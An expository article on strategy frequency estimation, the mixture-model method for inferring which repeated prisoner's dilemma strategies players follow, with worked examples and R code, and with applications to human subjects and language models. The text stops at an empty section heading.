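# Estimating which repeated-game strategies a language model plays: the strategy frequency method and what it can show about motives

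## Repeated games, strategies and the limits of a cooperation rate

Strategy frequency estimation is a statistical method for inferring what share of the players in a repeated game followed each of several possible rules, using a record of who cooperated and who defected. Experimental economists developed it to study people in the laboratory. Researchers now also apply it to learning algorithms and to large language models, which companies increasingly use to negotiate and make decisions for users. A model that cooperates with everyone and a model that cooperates only with cooperators can produce identical records until a partner defects, after which only the first keeps cooperating with that partner.

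### The game and its repetition

The usual test bed is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. If both cooperate, each gets R (reward), and if both defect, each gets P (punishment). If only one defects, the defector gets T (temptation) and the cooperator gets S (the "sucker's payoff"). The game is a prisoner's dilemma if T > R > P > S. Definitions often also require that 2R > T + S, so that two players cannot do better by taking turns exploiting each other than by always cooperating.

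Dal Bó and Fréchette (2011), in *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, ran an influential experiment with 266 New York University undergraduates in which T was 50 points, P was 25, S was 12, and R was 32, 40 or 48 depending on the session. The entries are the points that go to the player choosing the row:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | R = 32, 40 or 48 | S = 12 |
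| **Player defects** | T = 50 | P = 25 |

In a single play of this game, a selfish player has no reason to cooperate. Defecting earns 50 instead of R against a cooperator, and 25 instead of 12 against a defector. The game is a dilemma because if both players defect, each earns 25, which is less than the R each would earn if both cooperated.

A supergame is one complete repeated game against one opponent. After each round, a random draw decides whether there will be another, and the chance that there will be is the continuation probability, δ. Roth and Murnighan introduced this random ending to laboratory experiments in 1978. Dal Bó and Fréchette used δ = 1/2 and δ = 3/4, for which the expected length, 1/(1 − δ), is two and four rounds, and their subjects each played between 23 and 77 supergames. The ending is random because if both players know which round is the last, a selfish player will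 defect in it. That leaves no future cooperation to protect in the round before, so a selfish player will defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

Suppose that R = 40 and δ = 3/4, and that the opponent cooperates until someone defects and then defects for good. A player who always cooperates earns 40 points a round for an expected four rounds, or 160 in total. A player who always defects earns 50 in the first round and 25 a round for an expected three more, or 125 in total. So even a player who cares only about their own points does better by cooperating. With R = 32 and δ = 1/2, cooperating against the same opponent earns 64 points and defecting earns 75, so the threat of retaliation is not enough to deter such a player from defecting.

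Players may not cooperate even when cooperation can pay. In *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, a survey of the experiments, Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016) recall the "folk theorem" of repeated games. If players are patient enough, equilibrium play can produce any feasible payoffs that give each player at least what it could secure alone. Permanent defection and permanent cooperation are then both equilibria, so an experimenter cannot predict behavior from theory alone. In the 2011 experiment, subjects cooperated in about 10% of all choices when R was 32 and δ was 1/2, and in 76% when R was 48 and δ was 3/4. When R was 32 and δ was 3/4, they cooperated in only 20%, although cooperation could have been an equilibrium.

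### Six strategies

A strategy is a rule that gives an action for every possible history of play, including histories that never come about. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) defines it more generally, as a map from the history of both players' actions to a probability for each action. The six strategies that Dal Bó and Fréchette put on their list in 2011, because of their standing in the theoretical literature, all prescribe one definite action each time:

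- **ALLC** and **ALLD**: always cooperate; always defect.
- **TFT** (tit-for-tat): cooperate first, then copy the opponent's last action.
- **GRIM** (grim trigger): cooperate until someone defects, then defect for the rest of the supergame.
- **WSLS** (win-stay-lose-shift): cooperate first, then cooperate only if both players chose the same action in the last round.
- **T2**: cooperate, answer a defection with two rounds of defection, then cooperate again.

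In the table, C stands for cooperate and D for defect.

| Strategy | First round | After both cooperated | After only the opponent defected | After only the player defected | After both defected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLC | C | C | C | C | C |
| ALLD | D | D | D | D | D |
| TFT | C | C | D | C | D |
| GRIM | C | C, if nobody defected earlier | D | D | D |
| WSLS | C | C | D | D | C |
| T2 | C | C, unless still punishing | D, for two rounds | D while punishing, otherwise C | D while punishing, otherwise C |

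Sources differ on two of these names. The 2011 paper describes GRIM as reacting to the other player's defection, while in the 2016 survey any defection, including the player's own, triggers permanent punishment. The table uses the survey's version. The two versions differ only if the player itself defects first, by mistake. Bland's textbook chapter *Application: Strategy Frequency Estimation* labels T2 "tit for two tats", a name more often used for a rule that retaliates only after two defections.

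The differences between the rules are easiest to see when a partner defects once and then cooperates steadily. An ALLC player keeps cooperating. A TFT player retaliates for one round and a T2 player for two. A GRIM player never cooperates again. Neither does a WSLS player, despite the strategy's mild reputation, because it defects again after each round in which it alone defected. It would return to cooperation only after a round of mutual defection.

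Six strategies are a small selection. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) uses thirteen programmed strategies just as opponents for the models in its cooperation games, including a "generous" tit-for-tat that forgives a defection 10% of the time. Saying that a player "follows" one of these strategies is a compact way to describe how the player's actions depend on what has happened. Dal Bó and Fréchette do not claim that people form a strategy in their heads and then execute it, and the same modest reading suits a language model.

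### What a cooperation rate leaves out

The simplest summary of play is the cooperation rate, the share of rounds in which a player cooperates. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) criticise earlier studies of language models for usually reporting only this rate, measured under one set of payoffs, and not the decision rule that produced it. A rate of 60% might then reflect a stable trait of the model, the particular payoffs and wording, or a rule that would produce a quite different rate against another opponent.

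A five-round supergame is enough to show the problem. Let R be 40 and let the opponent play C, D, C, D, D.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Cooperation rate | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent | C | D | C | D | D | | |
| TFT player | C | C | D | C | D | 60% | 139 |
| WSLS player | C | C | D | D | C | 60% | 139 |
| T2 player | C | C | D | D | C | 60% | 139 |

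All three players cooperate in three rounds out of five and earn 139 points. The opponent earns 177 points against each of them, so adding its payoff to the summary would not help distinguish them. The order of the actions separates the TFT player from the other two, because it acts differently in round 4. But the WSLS player and the T2 player act the same way in every round, so no statistical method could use this record to tell them apart. Had the opponent cooperated in round 4, the T2 player would have gone back to cooperating in round 5 and the WSLS player would have defected again.

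Strategies are hardest to tell apart when players cooperate steadily. Dal Bó and Fréchette point out in their survey that if every player in an experiment follows GRIM, the experimenter sees cooperation in every round and never learns how anyone would have reacted to a defection. The data would look the same if every player followed ALLC, TFT, WSLS or T2. A high cooperation rate makes a model look safe to deal with, but it also leaves the least evidence of how the model treats a defector.

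The survey gives two reasons why it is not enough to count how often a player cooperates after each kind of round and compare the counts with the table of strategies. This method leaves out any rule with a memory longer than one round, such as T2. It also ignores that the partner's last action was partly a response to what the player had done the round before.

People can cooperate at similar rates while playing different strategies. In *Playing Against the Machine*, Anwar and Georgalos (2026) had 234 people play supergames with δ = 0.8, most of them against the language model GPT-5.2 and the rest against another person. When players could chat before every round, people cooperated with the model in 85% of rounds, about 8 percentage points more than with a human partner, and by the last three supergames the gap was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. The most common estimated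 strategy against a human was TFT, at 40%. Against the model, TFT disappeared and ALLC was the most common, also at 40%, compared with 15% against a human.

This result shows the value of estimating strategies, but Anwar and Georgalos warn that cooperation was so high that few supergames included any defection. The estimates therefore describe play that is consistent with a strategy, and do not cleanly separate unconditional cooperators from conditional ones. The finding may well be right, but it rests on the few supergames in which someone defected.

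### Where the method came from

Economists first encountered the problem of hidden decision rules in games that people play only once. Stahl and Wilson pioneered the use of mixture models to address it in *Experimental evidence on players' models of other players* (1994) and *On Players' Models of Other Players* (1995). A mixture model treats the population as a blend of types, each with its own rule, and estimates each type's share from the players' choices. The 1995 paper used symmetric games with three options per player and proposed five types of imperfectly rational player, who differ in what they assume about other players and in how reliably they find their best option. It also tested for a type with fully rational expectations and rejected it.

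Dal Bó and Fréchette applied the idea to repeated games in 2011. They acknowledged that the task is impossible in its pure form, since there are infinitely many strategies and only finite data. They therefore fixed a short candidate list (the six strategies above), assumed that each subject keeps to one strategy across supergames but sometimes makes a mistake, and found the shares that make the observed choices most likely. They used only supergames that began after a subject's first 110 rounds of play, by which time behaviour had probably settled. Together, ALLD and TFT accounted for 80% of the data.

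The strategies estimated from subjects' choices may not be the ones they actually used. To check this, Dal Bó and Fréchette (2019), in *Strategy Choice in the Infinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, had subjects state their strategies and compared these with those estimated from their round-by-round choices. Most subjects chose ALLD, TFT or GRIM. The statistical methods recovered the stated strategies fairly well, "but only under certain conditions", so their reliability for a language model depends on what those conditions are and whether the experiment meets them.

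### Which rule, and why

Strategy frequency estimation directly addresses which rule a player is following in a record of play, but it does not directly address why the player follows that rule. Explaining why means asking what the cooperation is for, and three answers matter most.

Cooperation is self-interested when a player chooses it for the sake of its own long-run payoff, as did the player in the earlier example who preferred 160 points to 125. It is norm-based when the player chooses it to follow a rule, such as keeping agreements or returning good for good, whether or not this raises its own payoff. It is welfare-based when the player chooses it because it raises the two players' total payoff. With R = 40, that total is 80 points in a round of mutual cooperation, 62 when one player defects and 50 when both do.

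Three players might all use tit-for-tat (TFT) for different reasons. The first retaliates after a defection because it would lose points later if its partner could defect freely. The second retaliates because it believes in treating others as they treat it, and would do so even if it knew the supergame was about to end. The third retaliates because it wants the highest possible total score for both players and expects a round of punishment to bring its partner back to cooperating. All three act the same way in every round of every supergame. An estimate that put the share of TFT at 100% would be correct, but it would not show which of the three motives a player had.

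Studies of human motives have therefore used more than the choices people make in an ordinary repeated game. In one experiment described in the 2016 survey, Reuben and Suetens let subjects choose one action to apply if the round was the last and another if it was not. Subjects defected more often in the last round, and few cooperated there even when they knew that the other player was cooperating. Dreber and colleagues asked subjects for their reasons, and most gave "earning the most points in the long run" as the main one. Dal Bó and Fréchette conclude that cooperation among people in these games is mainly strategic. That conclusion may not hold for language models. Anwar and Georgalos cite work by Bauer, Liebich and Kosfeld that describes the models' behaviour as conditional welfare maximisation.

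## Estimating strategy shares by maximum likelihood

To estimate how common each strategy is, an analyst works out which move each candidate strategy prescribes at every point in the recorded play and counts how often each player made that move. The analyst then finds the shares that make all the players' counts together most probable. The calculation doesn't use payoffs, so the estimated shares depend only on what players did.

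### From a record of play to match counts

The data need one row per decision, giving the player, the supergame, the round, the player's action and the opponent's action. The analyst adds a column for both players' actions in the previous round, since most candidate strategies respond to them. This entry is blank in the first round of a supergame, when every strategy starts over.

It helps to write each strategy as a finite-state automaton, which is a small set of states, each with its own action, and a rule for moving between them after each round. Dvorak points out in *stratEst*, a guide to his software package of the same name, that GRIM needs only two states, even though it seems to require a long memory. It cooperates in the first and defects in the second, which it never leaves. T2 needs three states, one for cooperating and one for each of its two rounds of punishment.

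Suppose an opponent defects once, in round 2 of a five-round supergame, and the player responds by defecting once, in round 3. The lower rows of the table show the action each candidate strategy prescribes.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent's action | C | D | C | C | C | |
| Player's action | C | C | D | C | C | |
| ALLC | C | C | C | C | C | 4 |
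| ALLD | D | D | D | D | D | 1 |
| TFT | C | C | D | C | C | 5 |
| GRIM | C | C | D | D | D | 3 |
| WSLS | C | C | D | D | C | 4 |
| T2 | C | C | D | D | C | 4 |

The analyst applies each strategy to the history that actually occurred, including the player's own departures from that strategy, and not to the history the strategy would have produced. This is easy to get wrong in the WSLS row. A player following WSLS would have defected in rounds 4 and 5. But this player and the opponent both cooperated in round 4, so WSLS prescribes cooperation in round 5.

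The analyst repeats this for every supergame and adds up the matches. Each player i then has a total number of actions, n_i, and a match count, f_ik, for each candidate strategy k. The total n_i usually differs between players because supergames end at random.

### The likelihood

People and language models rarely follow a simple rule perfectly. If the analyst assumed they did, a single action that didn't match a strategy would rule it out, and soon no candidate would be left. The model therefore includes a tremble, ε, the probability that a player takes the action its strategy does not prescribe. ε lies between 0 and 1/2, so a player is always more likely to follow its strategy than to depart from it.

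If player i follows strategy k, each match has probability 1 − ε and each mismatch has probability ε. The probability of the player's whole record is then:

L_ik = (1 − ε)^(f_ik) × ε^(n_i − f_ik)

The formula uses only the counts. The model treats trembles as independent, so the rounds in which they happened don't matter. As Bland notes in *Application*, an analyst can compute the counts once, before the estimation starts.

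With ε = 0.06, the supergame in the table has a likelihood of 0.94^5, or about 0.73, under TFT. Under ALLC, which matches one action fewer, the likelihood is 0.94^4 × 0.06, or about 0.05. Each extra match multiplies the likelihood by 0.94/0.06, or about 15.7, so over a few dozen actions, small differences in match counts produce very large differences in likelihood.

Nobody observes which strategy a player follows. The probability of player i's record is therefore an average of the likelihoods under all the candidates, with the shares π_k as weights. Multiplying these averages across players and taking the natural logarithm gives the mixture log-likelihood:

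ln L(π, ε) = Σ_i ln( Σ_k π_k L_ik )

The analyst looks for the shares and the tremble ε that make this number as large as possible, with no share below zero and the shares adding up to one. With six candidate strategies, the analyst estimates six free parameters, ε and five shares, because the sixth share follows from the other five.

The formula assumes that players do not switch strategies and that they all tremble at the same rate. *Heterogeneous trembles and model selection in the strategy frequency estimation method* (Bland, 2020) relaxes the second assumption by letting the tremble rate differ between subjects.

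Code for this calculation should use logarithms throughout, because double precision rounds very small probabilities to zero. For example, a player who matches a strategy in 500 of 1,000 recorded actions has a log-likelihood of about −1,438 at ε = 0.06, and the corresponding probability would be stored as zero.

### Finding the maximum

No formula gives the maximum directly, because the unknown shares appear in a sum inside a logarithm. If the analyst knew which strategy each player followed, the shares would be simple proportions and the tremble would be the overall rate of mismatches. The expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm, which Dempster, Laird and Rubin described in 1977, therefore alternates between guessing the players' strategies and recalculating the shares.

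1. Choose starting values for the shares and for ε, with every share above zero.
2. In the expectation step, compute the probability that each player follows each strategy, given the current values: θ_ik = π_k L_ik / Σ_m π_m L_im, where the sum runs over all the candidates m.
3. In the maximisation step, set each share π_k to the average of θ_ik over players. Set ε to the expected number of mismatches, Σ_i Σ_k θ_ik (n_i − f_ik), divided by the total number of actions.
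4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the log-likelihood stops rising by more than a tiny amount.

The posterior probability that player i follows strategy k, θ_ik, combines how well the strategy fits the player's record with how common the strategy is among all the players. A rare strategy must therefore fit the record better than a common one to have the same posterior probability.

Substituting step 2 into step 3 shows why some shares fall to zero. Each pass multiplies π_k by the average, over players, of L_ik divided by the likelihood of that player's record under the current mixture. If this average is below 1, strategy k explains the records worse than the mixture does, and its share shrinks. If that remains true at every pass, the share approaches zero. The starting values must all be positive because a share that starts at zero stays there.

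The algorithm never lowers the likelihood, so it can get stuck on a local maximum, a peak lower than the highest one. This cannot happen when ε is fixed, because the log-likelihood is then a concave function of the shares and any peak is the highest. An analyst whose model has a single tremble probability can therefore run the algorithm at many values of ε between 0 and 1/2 and keep the result with the highest likelihood. The algorithm can still get stuck in models with more unknowns, such as those that also estimate the strategies' probabilities of cooperating. Dvorak's package makes a series of short runs from random starting points and begins a longer run from the best of them.

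This problem has affected at least one published estimate. Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber estimated the shares of eleven strategies in a 2012 experiment in which noise sometimes changed the players' intended actions. When Dvorak re-estimated the model, he reproduced their published shares, but in one of the four treatments he also found a solution with a higher likelihood than theirs.

Restarting the algorithm does not help if two candidate strategies have the same match count for every player. Any division of their combined share between them then fits equally well, so the likelihood has no single maximum. The algorithm still returns one answer, but it divides the combined share in the same ratio as the starting values.

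### Six subjects from the 2011 experiment

Bland's *Application* lists the match counts for six of Dal Bó and Fréchette's subjects, all from the treatment with R = 32 and δ = 1/2. This treatment is the only one in which even the threat of permanent retaliation cannot make cooperation worthwhile. Dropping the early supergames leaves 25 actions per subject. The last column adds the log-likelihood under ALLD at ε = 0.06, Bland's estimate of the tremble for this treatment.

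| Subject | ALLD | ALLC | GRIM | TFT | WSLS | T2 | Log-likelihood under ALLD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | 4 | 13 | 13 | 8 | 9 | −12.6 |
| 2 | 25 | 0 | 17 | 16 | 1 | 13 | −1.5 |
| 3 | 25 | 0 | 17 | 17 | 0 | 13 | −1.5 |
| 4 | 22 | 3 | 14 | 15 | 3 | 12 | −9.8 |
| 5 | 25 | 0 | 17 | 15 | 2 | 13 | −1.5 |
| 6 | 13 | 12 | 5 | 11 | 11 | 9 | −34.6 |

Subject 3 defected every time but still matches TFT in 17 actions. WSLS matches none of this subject's actions, so both players must have defected in every round that was followed by another in the same supergame. TFT would then have defected in every round except the first of each supergame, so the eight mismatches must be the opening rounds of eight supergames. Because of those eight mismatches, this subject's actions are more than three billion times as likely under ALLD as under TFT.

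Subject 1 cooperated in four of 25 actions, so the log-likelihood under ALLD is 21 × ln 0.94 + 4 × ln 0.06, or about −12.6. Under GRIM, with 13 matches and 12 mismatches, it is about −34.6. At this tremble rate, four or more trembles in 25 actions would happen about 6% of the time, so ALLD is a believable but imperfect description of subject 1.

ALLD is again the best candidate for subject 6, but it matches only 13 of the 25 actions, for a log-likelihood of −34.6. Choosing each action by a fair coin flip would give a log-likelihood of 25 × ln 0.5, or −17.3, which makes the record about 30 million times as likely under coin flipping as under ALLD. If the subject followed ALLD with a 6% tremble, the chance of 12 or more mismatches would be about five in a billion.

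The mixture model nevertheless assigns subject 6 almost certainly to ALLD. Bland's estimated shares for this treatment are 83% for ALLD, 9% for TFT and 2% for each of the others. ALLC, the next-best fit, matches one fewer of the subject's choices, which makes its likelihood 15.7 times lower, and its share is also much smaller. Multiplying shares by likelihoods and rescaling gives ALLD a posterior probability of 99.8%. With equal shares for all six strategies, the figure would still be 93%, so most of that confidence comes from how well ALLD fits this subject's choices rather than from the other subjects.

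So a high posterior probability means that a strategy is more probable than the other candidates, but it may still describe the player very badly. The model divides each player's probability among the listed strategies, with no category for "none of these". The 2011 treatment had 44 subjects, so classifying subject 6 as ALLD adds about 2 percentage points to that strategy's share, even though the subject cooperated in 12 of 25 actions.

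Such a subject also raises the estimated tremble. If an analyst runs the EM algorithm on these six subjects alone, starting from equal shares and ε = 0.06, the first pass moves the ALLD share to 98.9% and ε to 0.127. The algorithm then converges on 100% ALLD because ALLD has the highest match count for all six. The final tremble is 19 mismatches in 150 actions, or 0.127. Subject 6 accounts for 12 of the 19, and without this subject the tremble would be 0.056. A high estimated tremble may mean that everyone is somewhat careless, or that most players follow their strategies closely and a few follow something else.

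Subject 6 may not have chosen at random, even though the coin fit this subject's actions best. The subject did the opposite of what GRIM prescribes in 20 of 25 actions, and a fair coin would produce 20 or more such actions only about once in 500 attempts. A rule that defects at first and cooperates after a defection would give a log-likelihood of −15.3 at the same tremble, which is better than the coin's. One subject is weak evidence for that rule, especially since the rule came from searching the data for a better fit. But it is at least as good a guess as random choice, and a much better one than ALLD.

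An analyst can catch such cases by reporting, alongside the estimated shares, how many actions each player's best strategy matches, and by comparing that strategy's likelihood with the coin's. At ε = 0.06, a strategy has a higher likelihood than the coin only if it matches at least 77% of the actions, or 20 out of 25. Subjects 1 to 5 pass this test under ALLD, and subject 6 fails it under every candidate.

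### Standard errors and shares of zero

The simplest standard errors are calculated from the posterior probabilities. In Dvorak's calculation, each player contributes the difference between θ_ik, the posterior probability that player i uses strategy k, and π_k, the strategy's estimated share. Larger differences mean more information about the share. If the data clearly assign every player to one strategy, the standard error is close to that of an ordinary proportion, √(π_k(1 − π_k)/N) for N players. If the data barely distinguish the strategies, each θ_ik is close to π_k, so the differences are small and the standard error is larger.

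For Dal Bó and Fréchette's treatment with R = 32 and δ = 1/2, maximum likelihood puts the ALLD share at 92%. With 44 subjects, the formula for a proportion gives a standard error of about 4 percentage points, but their bootstrapped standard error is 8.5 points, roughly twice as large. Correlated play among subjects in the same session could produce such a gap, but so could other features of their bootstrap.

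A bootstrap estimates uncertainty by resampling the data. The analyst draws N players from the sample with replacement, keeps all of each drawn player's actions, re-estimates the shares, and repeats this many times. The spread of these estimates serves as the standard error. Dvorak (2023), which introduces the *stratEst* package, recommends this method for statistical tests because the simpler calculation can understate the uncertainty when a share is close to zero or one.

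Resampling should draw whole players rather than single actions. Subject 3's 25 defections all come from one person's strategy, so treating them as independent would make the shares look far more precise than they are. Subjects in the same session are not independent either, because they play one another, and one unusually aggressive subject can change how many others behave. Resampling whole sessions would allow for this, but Dal Bó and Fréchette ran three sessions per treatment, and drawing three with replacement gives only ten distinct samples, which is too few for a reliable standard error.

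Estimates of exactly zero need particular care. In the same treatment, Dal Bó and Fréchette report a share of 0.000 for ALLC with a standard error of 0.000. If no subject in the sample resembles ALLC, no resample will contain one either, so the bootstrap returns zero every time. Some people in the wider population may still always cooperate. Suppose the analyst classified all 44 subjects without error and found no unconditional cooperators. A true share as high as 6.6% would still produce that result one time in twenty. Ordinary significance tests do not solve the problem, since they assume the true value is not at the edge of the possible range.

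### The Bayesian version

A Bayesian analyst starts with a prior distribution over the shares and updates it with the same likelihood. Bland's *Application* uses a Dirichlet distribution, the standard choice for proportions that add up to one. Bland sets all six of its parameters to 1, which makes every combination of shares equally probable in advance and gives each strategy an expected share of 1/6. The program Stan then draws many values of the shares and the tremble from the updated distribution, and Bland reports their means and standard deviations.

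Bland's estimates are closer to 1/6 than the maximum likelihood estimates are. For R = 32 and δ = 1/2, ALLD falls from 92% to 83%, TFT rises from 8% to 9%, and the four strategies that had shares of zero rise to 2% each. Bland attributes this to the prior, and a short calculation shows that the prior explains all of it. When the data classify players clearly, this prior has the same effect on the average as adding six imaginary subjects, one for each strategy. ALLD's 92% of 44 subjects is about 40.5 people. Adding one and dividing by 50 gives 83%. A strategy with no followers gets 1/50, or 2%.

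The prior's influence is small with 44 subjects but large in small samples. If an experiment had only ten players and all of them clearly followed TFT, the estimated share of TFT would be 11/16, or 69%. Doubling the length of every supergame would not change this, because the prior's influence depends on the number of players, not the number of actions. But the Bayesian version gives more sensible estimates for strategies that nobody in the sample seems to follow. In the 2011 treatment, it estimates ALLC's share at 2% with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, while maximum likelihood gave zero for both.

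The fall in each share's standard deviation after seeing the data also shows how much the data contributed. With six strategies, the prior standard deviation of each share is 14 percentage points. It falls to 5 points for ALLD in the treatment with R = 32 and δ = 1/2. In the most cooperative treatment, with R = 48 and δ = 3/4, it is still 12 points for TFT, so the relatively few defections there provided little information about how many subjects were playing tit-for-tat.

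The same approach works for strategies that randomise. In a second chapter, also called *Application*, Bland re-analyses an experiment by Anwar and Georgalos in which groups of four decided in turn whether to invest in a shared project. One of the four candidate strategies invests with probability 0.528 in certain situations, and for those situations the likelihood uses 0.528 in place of 1 − ε or ε. The standard deviation of each share fell from about 19 percentage points in the prior to between 5 and 9 in the posterior.

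Bland also asked whether the mix of strategies differed between the experiment's three treatments. He gave five versions of the model equal prior probability. The version in which both shares and trembles could differ between treatments ended up with a probability of 55%. Two versions with common shares got 20% and 25%, and the other two got almost none. The chapter prints the same code for both versions with common shares, so they may be one model counted twice. If so, the probability that the shares differed is closer to 70%. Either way, the evidence that the treatments changed people's strategies is weak. Comparing only the estimated shares might have led an analyst to conclude otherwise, because the share of unconditional investors ranged from 10% to 39% across treatments.

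### The stratEst package

Researchers can write the estimation themselves in a few dozen lines, and Bland publishes his Stan code. Dvorak's stratEst, a free package for the statistical language R, does most of the work automatically. It includes the 2011 data and the six strategies, so a few commands are enough to reproduce Dal Bó and Fréchette's estimates:

```r
library(stratEst)
prepared <- stratEst.data(DF2011, input = c("choice", "other.choice"),
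                          input.lag = 1, choice = "choice")
fit <- stratEst.model(data = prepared, sample.id = "treatment",
                      strategies = strategies.DF2011)
fit$shares
```

The first function adds the column with both players' previous actions. The second fits the mixture, and its `sample.id` argument makes it estimate separate shares and a separate tremble for each treatment. To analyse other data, a user supplies a table in the same format and either picks strategies from the built-in lists or defines new ones as automata.

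The package can also relate strategies to the characteristics of the players. This version of the model replaces the share π_k with a probability that depends on, say, a subject's age, using the same kind of equation as multinomial logistic regression. Dvorak recommends estimating everything at once, and warns that first assigning each player to the most probable strategy and then running a regression on the assignments makes the effects look smaller than they are whenever the assignments are uncertain.

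To check that the program works, he simulated 10,000 data sets from a model with two strategies, each with 100 players and ten games of five rounds. A test at the 5% level should reject the true share in 5% of the data sets. It did so in 5.4% with the simpler standard errors and 5.5% with bootstrapped ones. This is good evidence that the algorithm and the standard errors are correct, but the simulated data made estimation easy. The simulated players reacted to inputs that the computer drew at random, which gave the two strategies constant opportunities to behave differently, and real play may offer far fewer of them.

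For that reason, Dvorak advises users to simulate data from their candidate strategies and check that the estimation recovers the shares before they fit the model to real play. The package only handles discrete actions, so it cannot be used when players choose, for example, how much money to contribute on a continuous scale. The user must also specify how each automaton moves between states. The package can estimate how likely a strategy is to cooperate in each state and can drop strategies that add little, but it cannot find a pattern of memory and response that the user left off the list of candidates.

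## Choosing the candidate strategies and the model of mistakes

Strategy frequency estimation can find only strategies on the candidate list, so a player who follows an unlisted strategy still counts towards a listed one. Backhaus and Breitmoser (2024), in *Individual Strategy Choice in the Repeated Prisoner’s Dilemma*, describe an extreme case in which the list contains only ALLD and TFT. The estimation would then divide all the players between those two, even if nobody used either. The model of mistakes also matters, because it determines how far a player can depart from a strategy and still count as following it.

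### From six strategies to twenty

The 2011 list has no strategy that tolerates a first defection but punishes later ones. ALLC never punishes a defection, while TFT, GRIM, WSLS and T2 all punish the first one. Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber needed a wider range for *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* because a defection in their 2012 experiment could be an accident. The computer reversed each chosen action with a fixed probability, 1/8 in most treatments. It told players when it had reversed their own action but not when it had reversed their partner's. The 384 subjects played supergames with δ = 7/8, which are long enough to show whether people react to more than the previous round.

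A strategy is lenient if it does not retaliate after the first defection, and forgiving if it tries to return to cooperation after punishing. TFT is forgiving but not lenient. The twenty strategies on the 2012 list are the six from 2011 and these fourteen:

| Type | Strategy | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient and forgiving | TF2T (tit-for-two-tats) | Defect only if the opponent defected in both of the last two rounds |
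| | TF3T | Defect only if the opponent defected in all of the last three rounds |
| | 2TF2T | Answer two defections in a row with two rounds of defection |
| Lenient, not forgiving | GRIM2, GRIM3 | Defect for good after two (or three) rounds in a row in which either player defected |
| Forgiving, not lenient | 2TFT | Defect if the opponent defected in either of the last two rounds |
| | 2WSLS | As WSLS, but with two rounds of punishment |
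| Defect first | D-TFT, D-TF2T, D-TF3T, D-GRIM2, D-GRIM3 | Defect in round 1, then follow the named rule |
| Ignore the opponent | False cooperator | Cooperate in round 1, then always defect |
| | Alternator | Defect in round 1, then alternate |

The added strategies mattered. In the noisy treatments where cooperation could be an equilibrium, subjects cooperated in 63–77% of the rounds right after a partner's first defection, compared with 13–42% in similar games without noise. The most common cooperative strategies were TF2T, 2TF2T and the lenient versions of GRIM, none of which is on the 2011 list. Fudenberg and colleagues estimate that 65% of subjects used a strategy with a memory longer than one round with noise and 28% did without it.

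### Where a missing strategy's share goes

Suppose 50 players follow ALLD, 50 follow TF2T, and nobody makes mistakes. The analyst uses the 2011 list, which does not include TF2T. Each player plays five eight-round supergames against a program scripted to defect in four rounds of each. Program A mostly spreads out its defections, and program B defects four times in a row.

| | Against program A | Matches | Against program B | Matches |
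|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program's actions | C D C D C D D C | | C D D D D C C C | |
| TF2T player's actions | C C C C C C C D | | C C C D D D C C | |
| ALLC prescribes | C C C C C C C C | 7 | C C C C C C C C | 5 |
| TFT prescribes | C C D C D C D D | 5 | C C D D D D C C | 7 |

None of the other four listed strategies matches more than five actions against either program. If everyone faces program A, the missing strategy's share therefore goes to ALLC, and the analyst reports 50% ALLD and 50% ALLC. If everyone faces program B, the share goes to TFT, and the analyst reports 50% ALLD and 50% TFT. If half of the players face each program, ALLC and TFT get 25% each. The players are the same in all three cases, but half of them appear to cooperate unconditionally in the first case and to reciprocate strictly in the second.

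The estimated tremble is a weak sign that a strategy is missing from the candidates. The TF2T players depart from the strategy the method assigns them in 250 of the experiment's 4,000 actions, so the estimate is about 6%, although nobody trembled. The estimate for real subjects in the 2011 treatment with R = 32 and δ = 1/2 was also 6%.

The same thing seems to have happened with the 2012 data. In *It's Payback Time*, Bigoni, Casari and colleagues added Payback, a strategy that resembles TFT but that players can sustain in equilibrium. When they re-estimated the shares, most of TFT's earlier share went to Payback. Many subjects probably did reciprocate, as the earlier estimate implied, but they may have done so with a strategy other than TFT.

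### How long the list should be

Adding a strategy to the list can never lower the maximum likelihood, because the estimation can always give the new strategy a share of zero. Likelihood alone would therefore always favour the longest list. Analysts usually compare lists with an information criterion, which rewards fit and charges for parameters. The most common is the Bayesian information criterion:

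BIC = −2 ln L + k ln N

Here k is the number of free parameters, N is the sample size, and lower values are better. With 44 players, an extra strategy has to raise the log-likelihood by at least 1.9, which is half of ln 44. Going from six strategies to twenty has to raise it by about 26. If N counts actions instead of players, and each player takes 25 actions, the same change has to raise it by 49, so a paper should state which N it uses.

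Backhaus and Breitmoser use a variant, ICL-BIC, that also penalises a model for failing to sort players clearly into strategies. The extra penalty on the log-likelihood scale is −Σ_i Σ_k θ_ik ln θ_ik, where θ_ik is the posterior probability that player i uses strategy k. A player adds zero to this penalty if the model assigns them to one strategy with certainty, and 0.69 if it splits the probability evenly between two. Keeping two nearly identical strategies on the list therefore increases the penalty.

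Short lists of strategies can do well by these standards. Bland considered 60 plausible versions of the model and selected one with just six strategies, taken from Dal Bó and Fréchette's survey. This may not hold for noisy games, where subjects seem to use strategies with longer memory.

Long lists are riskiest when supergames are short. TF3T, for example, differs from ALLC only after the opponent has defected three times in a row, which can't happen before round 4. With δ = 7/8, about two-thirds of supergames reach round 4. With δ = 1/2, only one in eight does, and the opponent will have defected in all three earlier rounds in only some of those. The estimated share for TF3T would then depend on a handful of actions, some of which may be trembles.

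Information criteria also don't correct for searching over many lists of strategies. If an analyst tries fifty lists on the same data and reports the best one, the BIC penalty covers only the parameters of that list. A better check is to estimate the shares from some of the supergames and see how well they predict play in the rest.

Sometimes the data can show how common a family of strategies is but not how common each member is. TF2T and 2TF2T differ only in whether they punish for one round or two, so an analyst may learn that a third of players are lenient and forgiving without learning how many use each strategy. It is then better to report the combined share. Its standard error should come from bootstrapping the sum, because an overestimate of one strategy often goes with an underestimate of the other.

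### Rules that look further back

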